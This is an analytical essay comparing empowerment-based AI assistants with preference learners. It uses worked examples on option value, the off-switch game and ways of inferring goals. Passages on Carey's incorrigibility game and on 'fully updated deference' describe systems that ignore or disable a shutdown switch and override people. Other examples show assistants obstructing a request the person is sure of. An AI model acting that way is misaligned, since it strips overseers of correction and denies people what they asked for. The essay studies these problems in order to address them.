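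Nehring (1999) studies choices of this kind, where chance determines the menu and the person then picks from it. The paper characterizes maximizing expected best reward by a preference for "more opportunities in expectation". Average bits fit that description once the prior includes people who would accept several outcomes, so the coin flip rules out one simple goal prior but not preference learning in general.

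No change of prior helps when the options are unreliable. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It works half the time, and otherwise ignores the button and serves either drink at random. People get the drink they want 75% of the time, and the machine's channel capacity is about 0.19 bits. Adding a light that shows whether the machine is working doesn't change how often people get the drink they want, because they still press the same button. But if the designer includes the light in the sensor reading, the capacity rises to 0.5 bits, because the reading now shows when the drink reliably indicates which button the person pressed.

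For any goal prior over drinks, the two machines give the same expected reward, but an assistant that maximizes channel capacity would still pay for the light, even if the person never looks at it and has no other way to get a drink. Premise 3 is therefore false for channel capacity in general.

Heitzig and Potham's measure handles this machine better. The formula behind it is

power = log₂ of the sum over goals g of C(g)^ζ

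where C(g) is the discounted probability that the person would attain goal g if they had it, and ζ is the reliability preference. In the drinks example, C is 0.75 for both tea and coffee, with or without the light, so the light adds nothing.

If ζ were 1, the sum would be N times the expected reward under equally likely goals. The measure would then rank any two situations exactly as a preference learner with a uniform prior and the same human model does, including under uncertainty. In the coin flip, one goal is attainable for certain and each of the other seven with probability one half, so the sum is 4.5 and the coin flip ranks higher than the guaranteed menu, which scores 4. At ζ = 2, each of those seven goals adds only a quarter, so the sum falls to 2.75 and the coin flip ranks below the guaranteed menu. The order switches at a ζ of about 1.22.

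Heitzig and Potham rule out ζ = 1 by axiom. They require that power increase when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which forces ζ above 1. This separates their measure from preference learning more sharply than the coin flip does. A person who always gets outcome A, or always gets outcome B, has 0 bits of power. If a fair toss decides between A and B and the person has no say, they have −1 bit at ζ = 2, so the toss ranks below both certain outcomes. An assistant that maximizes expected reward can't rank it that way, because the toss's expected reward is the average of the two rewards and can't be lower than both. Heitzig and Potham compare their formula to an economic theory that departs from expected utility by transforming probabilities.

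It is less clear that people benefit from the departure. One of Heitzig and Potham's reasons for choosing ζ = 2 is symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes at will has log₂ k bits, and if one of the k outcomes occurs at random instead, ζ = 2 gives them exactly −log₂ k. This symmetry helps calibrate a scale of power, but it doesn't show that people lose anything when a coin toss decides between two outcomes they like equally. A better reason would be that reliable options help people make plans, but a preference learner that looks far enough ahead would account for this benefit too.

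### What the theorem about effective empowerment proves

A theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* links effective empowerment to reward directly:

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

Rearranging the inequality gives J ≥ (e/β) × √E, where J is the person's average reward over the reward functions they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1, E is their effective empowerment, β is their rationality, and e is about 2.718. This bound applies when the person is Boltzmann-rational, the horizon is long enough, and every state is reachable. It also assumes that a fixed amount of reward is divided at random among the states, with every division equally likely.

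That last assumption is a goal prior. Myers and colleagues say the distribution can represent uncertainty about one person's objective or a population of people with different objectives. It also suits a logarithmic measure. Under this distribution, the expected best reward from k guaranteed outcomes out of N is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k)/N, which grows almost like the logarithm of k. In the coin-flip example, it is 0.23 for the flip and 0.26 for the guaranteed four, which is the same ranking as in bits.

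For other goal priors, according to Myers and colleagues, the argument needs a correction term that favours the states people are more likely to want. This helps the critics, because when some goals are more common than others, a designer who wants the guarantee has to put information about goals back into the objective.

The proof also relies on the person's reward. Over a very long horizon, an observer can learn about the distant future from a person's present action only by learning what the person wants. Effective empowerment therefore can't exceed the information that the person's actions carry about their reward. A lemma shows that the choices of a Boltzmann-rational person carry at most (β/e)² nats of this information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) when the values of the options lie between 0 and 1.

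The last step multiplies that limit by the square of the person's expected reward, which the lemma doesn't justify. For example, suppose a person at β = 1 makes a single choice between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, with even odds on which is which. They pick the better option 73% of the time, and their choice provides 0.11 nats of information about their reward. The lemma's limit is 0.14 nats, but the tighter limit used in the proof would be only 0.07. This example doesn't refute the theorem, because its single choice and all-or-nothing prior fall outside the theorem's assumptions, but it does show that the last step needs its own argument.

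Even if the theorem is correct, a lower bound on reward doesn't show which policy earns more. Suppose β equals e, so that the reward J must be at least √E, where E is effective empowerment. One assistant's policy produces an empowerment of 0.04 and a reward of 0.9, and another's produces 0.09 and 0.5. Both rewards exceed their lower bounds, which are 0.2 and 0.3. An assistant that maximized empowerment would choose the second policy, and the person would lose almost half their reward. The bound also falls as β rises, which happens when people get better at choosing. With E = 1, it is 0.27 at β = 10 and 0.1 at β = 27, although a better chooser should get more reward from the same options.

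Heitzig and Potham prove a related inequality for channel capacity in a single choice, where each outcome is a separate goal and the person always picks the best action. It implies that the expected reward under equally likely goals is at least 2^capacity/N. For the drinks machine without the light, this minimum is 0.57, and the actual expected reward is 0.75. Here too, more capacity raises the guaranteed minimum, but the actual reward can fall.

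Some empirical evidence supports a looser connection. Ellis and colleagues cite a study by Song and colleagues in which the effective empowerment of language-model agents correlated strongly with their success on web tasks. However, the study measured the agents' own empowerment, and even with a strong correlation across many tasks, empowerment and success can rank individual cases differently.

### People who choose imperfectly

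Mutual information measures whether actions and outcomes are connected, but not whether the connection is the one the person expects. If somebody swaps the labels on a reliable drinks machine, everyone who trusts the labels gets the wrong drink. Their expected reward is 0, but the machine still gives them 1 bit of channel capacity. It also gives them 1 bit of effective empowerment if half of them press each button. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that people know what their actions do. Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the right answer if the human model includes the mistaken belief, since the probability of attaining either goal is then 0.

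Effective empowerment can also fall when the person gets a better option. Suppose a resident uses two doors equally often, which gives 1 bit, and then gains a third door, to a garden. If they use the garden door 90% of the time and each of the others 5%, effective empowerment drops to 0.57 bits, although they still have both old doors and have gained one they like better. This violates the condition that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, so Kreps's theorem doesn't apply. A preference learner that expected the resident to choose sensibly would never prefer to keep the garden door locked.

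Choice overload leads to a different disagreement. Heitzig and Potham's robot limits the number of options it offers a person who makes mistakes. This can make the person less likely to get what they want, though it naturally looks like help that a reward maximizer wouldn't provide. Suppose there are 20 equally likely goals and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 2. With a menu of six, the person picks the option they want 60% of the time if it is there, but it is there only 30% of the time, so they get what they want 18% of the time. With all 20 options, they get it 28% of the time, so the longer menu is better for them.

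At ζ = 2, however, the shorter menu has 1.09 bits of power and the longer one 0.65, so the robot offers six options. The robot's caution comes from ζ, which makes six fairly dependable options count as more power than 20 undependable ones, and not from its human model, which a preference learner can share. If reading a long menu takes effort or causes stress, the shorter one may be better, but then the designer should include that effort or stress in the reward.

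### From an even count to a goal prior

Hybrids usually know something about the person's goal, so premise 4 matters more to them than the comparison with an even count does. Heitzig and Potham's suggested hybrid weights each goal by its current probability P(g):

power = log₂ of the sum over goals g of P(g) × C(g)^ζ

This measure ranks situations as the original does when P is uniform, and as an ordinary assistant would when P puts all its weight on one goal.

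This fits the critics' argument well, but the exponent matters between the two extremes. Suppose a traveller wants Rome with probability 0.6 and Paris with probability 0.4. A confirmed ticket is certain to get them to Rome. A standby ticket gives them a 70% chance of a seat to whichever city they want. The expected reward is 0.6 for the confirmed ticket and 0.7 for the standby ticket, so a preference learner chooses standby. At ζ = 2 the figures are 0.6 and 0.49, so the hybrid books Rome. The hybrid closes off Paris even though it is built on empowerment and has the same beliefs about the traveller as the preference learner.

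The critics can account for the other patches more easily. Restricting the variables is equivalent to using a prior that ignores some differences between outcomes. A designer can put a stated goal directly into the reward, and can add a harm filter or a rule of deference to either kind of assistant. A preference learner that also adopted Heitzig and Potham's limit on reducing people's total power would itself be a hybrid, and the two sides would then disagree only about what to call it.

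Ellis and colleagues describe both empowerment methods and learning from human preferences as special cases of assistance games. Fitting the same framework doesn't make the two equivalent, because maximizing empowerment and estimating the reward are different strategies for such a game.

### Doubt about the goal compared with a fixed bonus

Many hybrids add an option bonus to a learned goal, and for these the critics have a simple proposal. A designer who wants a more cautious assistant can make it doubt its estimate of the goal instead. For example, the assistant could replace its probability p that the traveller wants city A with a mixture of 75% of p and 25% of an even spread over all the cities:

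adjusted p = 0.75p + 0.25/N

In the booking example, with three cities and a flexible ticket worth 0.8, the doubting assistant books the fixed ticket when p is above 0.956. An assistant with an option bonus of weight 0.1 and no added doubt does so when p is above 0.958, so the two would be hard to tell apart by watching what they book.

The resemblance depends on the number of cities. An example shows this when the flexible ticket is worth only 0.5 and both assistants keep the same settings.

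| Cities on the flexible ticket | Threshold with 25% doubt | Threshold with a bonus of weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 1,024 | 0.67 | never books the fixed ticket |

With 1,024 cities, the bonus is 0.1 × 10 bits, or 1, so the flexible ticket scores 1.5, while a fixed ticket can't score more than 1. A traveller who certainly wants A loses half the value of the trip. The doubting assistant behaves differently because it moves only a quarter of the probability. Adding cities spreads that quarter more thinly, but the threshold can't rise above 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67.

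Doubt can also make an assistant obstructive. In the original example, an assistant with 30% doubt or more never books the fixed ticket, because its adjusted p is 0.8 or below even when the request is certain. But a designer can check whether 30% is reasonable by counting how often the assistant's confident guesses are wrong, whereas a bonus weight has no such direct interpretation.

For any single booking, some amount of doubt will lead to the same decision as the bonus. But to match the bonus across all bookings, the assistant would need about 25% doubt when the flexible ticket covers three cities and is worth 0.8, and more than 50% when it covers 1,024 and is worth 0.5. A preference learner would have no good reason to vary its doubt this way, because the number of destinations an airline offers is very little evidence of whether the assistant has misunderstood a traveller who asked for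 A.

### How far the reduction goes

Hybrids and preference learners rank actions in the same order for menus of guaranteed outcomes when the prior treats the outcomes alike. With a suitable mix of picky and flexible people, this extends to gambles over such menus. It does not hold in general, because no goal prior over the outcomes makes the rankings match for the light on the drinks machine or the toss between A and B. For the bonus for 1,024 cities, they do not match under any prior that a preference learner could plausibly have reached.

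The argument doesn't establish that the two approaches learn in the same way, because a ranking doesn't show how the designer obtained it. A designer can derive the same count of options from Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, a uniform goal prior or a sample of people's behaviour. The approaches also sometimes fail in different situations. An assistant with a fixed bonus obstructs a certain request when the alternative has enough options, while one with 25% doubt grants it at any number of options in the cheaper example.

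Defenders of hybrids can therefore reject the strongest form of the charge, but in most of these examples the difference leaves the person worse off. The bits-maximizer pays for a useless light, the robot with ζ = 2 offers a menu that satisfies fewer people, and the bonus keeps travellers from getting a ticket they are sure they want. In all of these comparisons, the preference learner has a correct goal prior and human model. A hybrid is more likely to have an advantage when one of these is wrong.

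## Option value in a preference learner, compared with a fixed option bonus

A preference learner can have a reason to keep options open even without an option bonus. If it is unsure what the person wants and expects to find out more, an option it closes now may turn out to be the right one. Shah, Freire and colleagues made this argument in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Rohin Shah explained its main example on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and she is at the office and can't answer questions. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot makes that first, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and then finishes the pie.

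This robot gets no reward for having three possible pies. Suppose the right pie is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. If all three fillings are equally likely, guessing is worth 0.33 on average and waiting is worth 0.9. If the robot were already 95% sure that Alice wanted apple, guessing would be worth 0.95, so the robot would finish the pie without asking.

Shah contrasts this robot with a system that has separate modules for estimating the reward and acting on the estimate. The acting module can't plan to ask Alice later, because questions aren't among its actions. The separation can also lead to pointless questions: a household robot built only to learn Alice's reward function might ask where she would hide if aliens landed, while a robot that learns and plans in a single process would ask only if it expected aliens. Shah adds that developers can train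 either kind of system with human feedback, since the distinction concerns what the finished system does.

Uncertainty has this effect only if the assistant expects to learn something. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out that an agent that can never learn more about its reward behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average reward.

### How the chance of learning creates option value

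In the booking example, the flexible ticket costs 0.2 more than the fixed one, and the traveller picks the flight on the day. Suppose instead that the assistant has to pick it. The traveller names the city in time with probability r, and otherwise the assistant goes with its best guess, city A. The flexible ticket then improves the chance of reaching the right city by

option value = r × (1 − p)

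where p is again the probability that the traveller wants A. The improvement requires both that the traveller replies and that the reply changes the plan. At r = 1, the assistant books the flexible ticket when p is below 0.8, as before. At r = 0.5, it does so only when p is below 0.6, and at r = 0.2 or less it never does.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, prove a more general version. Their assistant doesn't know the true reward, but at each step there is a fixed chance r that the person reveals it completely. Until then, the best policy is one that maximizes, with later steps discounted more heavily than usual,

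(1 − r) × expected reward now + r × expected value of acting optimally from here once the goal is known

Like a hybrid, the formula has a reward term and a term for future ability, but the weight r comes from the chance of learning, and the future term weights each possible goal by its probability. Once only one goal is left, the future term is the value of pursuing that goal, and alternatives to it add nothing. If the person will never reveal the goal, r is 0 and the future term disappears.

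This theorem concerns the assistant's options, not the person's. Turner and colleagues warn that an assistant that protects its own ability to act might stop people from correcting it. Measures of human empowerment do not create that incentive, because they count what the person can do.

An assistant can also use the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which compares the expected reward from acting, including any later correction by the user, with the expected reward from asking first, minus a penalty for the question. In the booking example, a question that settles the city raises the value of a fixed ticket from p to 1. At p = 0.95, the assistant should ask if the penalty is less than 0.05.

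Delaying a decision can help in the same way. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva's *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) studies an agent that chooses between a known reward and one it learns about through noisy observations as it moves. They find that waiting is often best, especially when the two rewards are hard to tell apart at first and waiting has little downside.

### The off-switch game

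Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a robot with an off switch. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose a robot's action has a 90% chance of helping a person by 1 and a 10% chance of harming them by 2. Acting at once is worth 0.9 − 0.2, or 0.7. If the robot waits, a person who knows what they want blocks the harmful cases, so waiting is worth 0.9. If the chance that the action helps rises to 99%, acting is worth 0.97 and waiting 0.99, so the advantage of waiting shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and is strictly better as long as the robot thinks both help and harm are possible.

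Waiting can be worse than acting if the person makes mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the robot in this example should wait only while the chance that the action helps is below about 97%. Above that, the person would, on average, block more good actions than bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

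For a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

incentive to wait = σ² × (how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess)

As the robot becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and the first term goes to zero. A designer could make the robot wait more often by having it overstate its uncertainty, but in the paper's calculations, the person does best on average when the robot's stated uncertainty matches what the evidence supports. Overstating uncertainty does more damage when the robot has more actions to choose from.

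### What happens as the estimate sharpens

The two designs behave differently mainly because option value shrinks to zero as the assistant becomes sure of the goal, while a fixed bonus stays the same. The table compares a preference learner with a hybrid that adds a bonus of weight 0.1 to the same learned goal. Each books the flexible ticket if the total benefit it assigns to the ticket exceeds the extra cost of 0.2.

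| Probability p that the traveller wants A | Option value | Fixed bonus | Learner books | Hybrid books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.16 | flexible | flexible |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.16 | fixed | flexible |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 | fixed | flexible |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.16 | fixed | fixed |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.16 | fixed | fixed |

The two assistants disagree only when p is between 0.80 and about 0.96. If the learner's probabilities are right, the hybrid makes the worse choice for the traveller whenever the two assistants disagree.

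Option value doesn't always fall to zero, because behaviour may not reveal the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what an assistant can infer when an action suits several goals. In the corridor, suppose that turning left is the only good way to the kitchen, but someone going to the cellar can turn either way. If the two goals are equally likely at first, one left turn raises the probability of "kitchen" to at most two thirds, even if the person never makes mistakes. The limit can also prevent a person from correcting the assistant. If the assistant starts out 80% sure of the cellar and the person wants the kitchen, their left turn raises the probability of "kitchen" only from 20% to 33%.

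The person may also still be learning what they like. Someone new to a city may not know which restaurants they prefer, so a varied week of bookings has option value even if the assistant knows everything they currently want. An assistant that treats early choices as final will become confident too soon. In simulations in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant that ignored that the person was still learning could leave them worse off than having no assistant.

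### A learner that is confident and wrong

The best argument for a fixed bonus is that a preference learner can be certain of the wrong goal. The learner's option value then disappears when the person most needs a way to correct the learner.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this in a small game. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a type of assistance game.) A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe alternative is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, so that the system assigns the bad case a value of 54 instead of −50. A faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. The person therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, which lowers the expected value by 2.5, more than the person can ever gain.

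A shutdown button doesn't help if the system decides whether to obey it. The faulty system expects to gain from continuing, so it treats the order to shut down as a mistake. If the designers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can earn 0.9 on average by asking for the safe action and shutting the system down if it disobeys. This protection fails if the system can find a route that avoids the button.

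A fixed bonus would also do little in Carey's example. The faulty system assigns an expected value of 28 to carrying on, the average of 2 and 54, and 0 to shutting down. A reward for obeying would therefore have to exceed 28, although the person can never gain more than 2. Carey considers giving the system a large reward for shutting down and finds that a system without the error would then shut itself down too, so the person would gain nothing. A bonus inside the objective can outweigh a moderate error elsewhere in it, but designers need a rule that the objective can't override to protect against a large error.

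A learner can also stop deferring without any programming error. Once an assistant has learned everything it can from a person, any remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to consult them. An essay on the website Arbital calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn about the goal only from the person's use of the switch. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

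In the booking formula, a fully updated assistant has r = 0. At p = 0.6, it books the fixed ticket even though it expects to be wrong 40% of the time. This is reasonable if its model is right, since waiting would not improve the choice. But if the traveller wants a city that the model leaves out, the assistant could only have learned this by deferring.

The argument is weaker when the person can use the options directly. If the traveller picks the flight, the flexible ticket is worth 0.8 even if the assistant never learns where they went. A preference learner that models the person's later choices will therefore keep options open for them after it has stopped asking questions, unless it estimates that it chooses better than they do. If it estimates that the traveller would board the wrong plane 30% of the time, it values the flexible ticket at only 0.5, and at p = 0.6 it books the fixed one.

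How often does a learner have to be wrong for a bonus to pay? Suppose it reports p = 0.95, but in a share q of such cases the true figure is 0.6. Without a bonus, it books the fixed ticket. With a weight between about 0.095 and 0.126, it books the flexible ticket here but would still accept a request that was certain. The traveller gains 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 in the cases where the learner was overconfident and loses 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 in the others. The bonus helps on average only if

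0.20 × q > 0.15 × (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 43%.

The share is lower if the mistakes are worse.

| True probability of A in the bad cases | Share of bad cases above which the bonus pays |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 0 | 16% |

In every row, the traveller actually wants A in 80% of cases at the break-even point. So the bonus helps when predictions the learner makes with 95% confidence are right less than 80% of the time. A designer can check this against the learner's past predictions.

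A learner that knew its own error rate, q, would do just as well without the bonus. It would report 0.95 − 0.35q instead of 0.95, and this falls below 0.8 exactly when q exceeds 43%.

Defenders can point out that designers don't know q when they release an assistant, and that a check on last year's travellers may not hold for new ones. But a designer who is unsure of q can use its average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of the assistant's confident predictions are unreliable after release, and otherwise 5% are. The average q is then 14.5%, which is too low for the bonus to be worthwhile in any row of the table. Designers who care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average outcome have a better reason to use the bonus, since the flexible ticket never leaves the traveller in the wrong city. However, they could also give a preference learner the same aversion to bad outcomes.

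A similar interpretation appears in research on *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) says that the penalty's weight loosely expresses the designer's beliefs about how far the stated reward might be wrong. On this view, a designer should change the weight as evidence about the learner's errors arrives. Turner and colleagues instead derive a weight for a related penalty from the chance of correction. The weight is r/(1 − r), where r is the chance that the person reveals the goal at each step, so it is 0.11 when r is 10% and 1 when r is 50%.

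### Commitments that people make knowingly

The drawback of a fixed bonus is clearest when someone wants fewer options. Suppose a saver asks an assistant to lock an account for a year, because they know they would otherwise spend some of the money. The locked account is worth 1 to them and the unlocked one 0.9. The unlocked account leaves four possible uses for the money, or 2 bits, and the locked one leaves a single use, or 0 bits. If the bonus has a weight above 0.05 per bit, it outweighs the 0.1 difference in value, and the assistant keeps the account unlocked. More evidence of the saver's preference would not change this, because the assistant already believes them.

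This kind of preference is common enough that economists have formal models of it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite models of temptation in which people can value commitment. Their preferences violate Kreps's condition that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, so a measure that always counts extra options as a benefit will misjudge what they want. A preference learner can represent a wish for fewer options, but it has to learn that wish first.

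The resistance from a bonus is limited. If the lock were worth 0.3 more to the saver, a weight of 0.1 would not prevent it. Some obstruction might protect people who commit in haste, but a learner can estimate the chance of regret. If one saver in ten urgently needs the money within the year, the learner can include that loss in the value of the lock, and it can treat someone with a large emergency fund differently from someone without one.

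*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes a less obstructive way to handle irreversible steps. It notes that methods that penalize high impact discourage a whole plan, whereas a learner that expects more information can carry out the plan and pause only before a step that would destroy option value. In the saver's case, the learner would set up the account, ask the saver to confirm, and then lock it. Answering takes the saver a moment, while a bonus could leave them without the lock.

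### Weights that rise with uncertainty

Calculating option value exactly can take a lot of computation, which gives designers a practical reason to use a simple bonus. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* notes that the methods available in 2021 for planning under an uncertain reward were computationally demanding and worked only in environments where preserving options didn't matter. Methods have improved since then. AssistanceZero handled an enormous number of goals in Minecraft, and Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. Still, a designer might want a bonus that is easy to compute and fades as the assistant learns.

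Kanwal and Tran propose something like this. In their framework, an assistant gives more priority to preserving a person's options as its confidence in its estimate of their preferences falls. They don't give a formula, but a simple version would multiply the bonus by the learner's chance of being wrong:

bonus = c × (1 − p) × log₂(number of cities)

With three cities and c = 0.63, the bonus is almost exactly 1 − p, which is the option value. The assistant therefore acts like a preference learner whose estimated chance of error is double the one it reports, and it books the fixed ticket when p is above 0.9. At p = 1 the bonus is zero, so the assistant always grants a request that is certain to be right.

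In this example, the design is the same as Bayesian option value (option value calculated from the learner's own probabilities) with the doubt doubled. But its bonus still grows with the number of options, as a fixed bonus does. With 1,024 cities and the same c, the assistant acts as if it were 7.3 times as likely to be wrong as its own probabilities imply.

A fading bonus also loses most of the protection against overconfidence. In the 43% example, the learner's estimate is p = 0.95, so the fading bonus is 0.05. The bonus and the option value add up to 0.10, which is less than the extra cost of 0.2, so the assistant books the fixed ticket. To protect a traveller from this mistake, the designer would need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't come from the learner, such as the learner's past accuracy. But the designer could give that measure to the learner and leave out the bonus.

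Kanwal and Tran's proposal differs more from ordinary option value when preferences conflict or change. They argue that people have several layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values, and that interaction with an assistant helps form them. Suppose someone wants to take a demanding job and also wants to spend more time with their family. There may be no hidden fact about which they prefer, so an assistant that would wait only to learn their preference has no reason to wait. An empowerment term would still favour leaving the decision open.

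A preference learner can reach the same result if it treats the person's eventual choice as the one that counts. Leaving the decision open then has option value, because the person may form a preference that the assistant can't predict. The designer has to decide that later preferences have this authority, and data about present preferences can't settle the question. Kanwal and Tran also want the assistant to avoid narrowing what people can value or believe. This goal goes beyond keeping tickets or jobs available, and a learner that takes preferences as fixed can't represent it.

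### When the learned reward already includes option value

So far, the preference learner has distinguished what people want in itself from what they want because it leads to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that common methods don't reliably do this. People often choose an action for what they expect to follow from it, but the standard method assumes that they judge only the reward within the clip or episode they see. If people compare single steps and the data are plentiful, the method learns each state's *value*, which includes expected future reward, and treats it as the reward.

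Their main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state worth 0. To reach a goal worth a large amount M, it has to pass through an intermediate state worth −1. Say M is 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, and the best policy earns about 0.19 per step. If a learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1, the agent can get 1 per step by staying there, compared with about 0.21 for completing the cycle. The agent therefore stays, and the person gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

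Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which an agent learned the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The player has to pass a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

People also want flexibility mostly for what follows from it, so a learned reward may already include its value. In the booking example, suppose people compare tickets by everything they expect from the trip. The flexible ticket then scores 0.8 and the fixed one p, and the standard method records these scores as the reward for buying each ticket. When the assistant plans ahead, it adds the reward for arriving, which is 1 for the flexible ticket and p on average for the fixed one. The totals are 1.8 and 2p, so the assistant books the fixed ticket only when p is above 0.9 instead of 0.8, because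 it counts the option value twice and the extra cost once.

An added bonus would count the same options a third time. At w = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.94, compared with 0.88 for a hybrid whose learned reward is correct. A designer who reused a weight chosen for a system without this problem would get a more obstructive assistant than expected.

A learner can avoid this double counting by attaching reward only to final outcomes, such as arriving in the right city. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes a choice model that fits reward and value separately, so expectations about the future don't have to count as reward. It also recommends that systems keep learning as they act and that they ask before taking a large risk. King Midas's genie, for example, could have asked whether he wanted his food to turn to gold too.

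Options are usually a means to an end, but a fixed bonus rewards the assistant for them as if they were the end. Marklund and colleagues say this is most dangerous when an agent can reach the real goal only rarely but can remain in a useful intermediate state indefinitely. Du and colleagues' hovering copilot was in this position, since a craft lands once but can hover for a long time.

Before adding a bonus, designers can test whether it would count option value twice. At equal prices, buying a flexible ticket should earn the same learned reward as buying a fixed one, because any benefit comes later in the trip. If the flexible ticket earns more, the learned reward already includes option value.

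## How much about the person a hybrid still has to learn

A preference learner needs both a goal prior and a human model. Defenders of empowerment say their designs need much less of this knowledge, which would be an advantage whenever it is missing or wrong. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* argues against inferring goals because people may act against their own goals, not know them, or change them, and because an assistant that pursues a slightly wrong goal can do serious harm.

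A proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal what somebody wants supports this defence. But most hybrids use learned goals somewhere, so it matters which parts of a design the proof affects.

### Why behaviour doesn't reveal goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split the explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*. The planner turns any reward function into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions the two produce together.

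"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof chooses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict every action perfectly.

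Suppose a person can take tea or coffee from a machine and always takes tea. At least three explanations fit.

| What the person wants | How they choose | What they take | What would help them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | They pick the drink they like more | Tea | Keeping tea in stock |
| Coffee | They pick the drink they like less | Tea | Getting them coffee |
| Either drink equally | They press the left button every time | Tea | Nothing |

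Few people deliberately pick the drink they like less, but someone who wants coffee and trusts swapped labels makes the same choice. The same ambiguity arises in more common cases. A person who spends their whole salary every month may want to spend it, or may want to save but keep failing.

We can't infer what a person values from their occasional lapses either. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 2, a person who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 takes tea 88% of the time. If we reverse the two values and set β to −2, so that the person tends to choose the option they value less, they still take tea 88% of the time.

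Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails here if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra instructions, so any explanation and its opposite are about equally simple. The three explanations in the table are close to the simplest possible, because an observer can construct them directly from the behaviour.

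A realistic explanation is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and state it as a conjecture. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the size of each such bias.

A wrong guess about the person's reward function could do a lot of harm. *Regret* is the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most it could have earned. According to an earlier theorem, if the assistant can't rule out any reward function, then for any policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible.

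A preference learner can still infer a great deal once it has what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which say what counts as a likely goal or as roughly rational behaviour. RLHF, for example, assumes that the response raters choose more often is the better one. Even a request for coffee is behaviour, and the assistant has to assume that people usually ask for what they want. People make such assumptions about each other too, and because their judgements often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation.

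### What empowerment methods need to know

The main designs need different information about the person.

| Design | What it needs to know about the person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | Which actions they could take, and the effects | Their behaviour and goals |
| Effective empowerment | Which actions they could take, and which they do take | Their reward and planner |
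| The coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues | Text that people have written, and a language model to predict it | Ratings and stated goals |
| The goal-based measure of Heitzig and Potham | How they would act under each possible goal | Which goal they have |
| Preference learning | How they would act under each goal, and how likely each goal is | |

Channel capacity needs the least information about the person, but this also makes it unrealistic. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, gives an example in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). Anyone with an internet connection could type a sequence of characters that gives them control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Channel capacity counts that money as within reach because it ignores that nobody can work out the sequence. Cannell concludes that a practical measure needs a realistic model of what an agent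 can compute.

Effective empowerment avoids this problem by using the person's actual behaviour. But the assistant has to observe the person's actions, which Myers and colleagues list as a main limitation because it can be difficult in practice. The assistant also has to learn by trial and error alongside the person, and they tested it only with simulated people.

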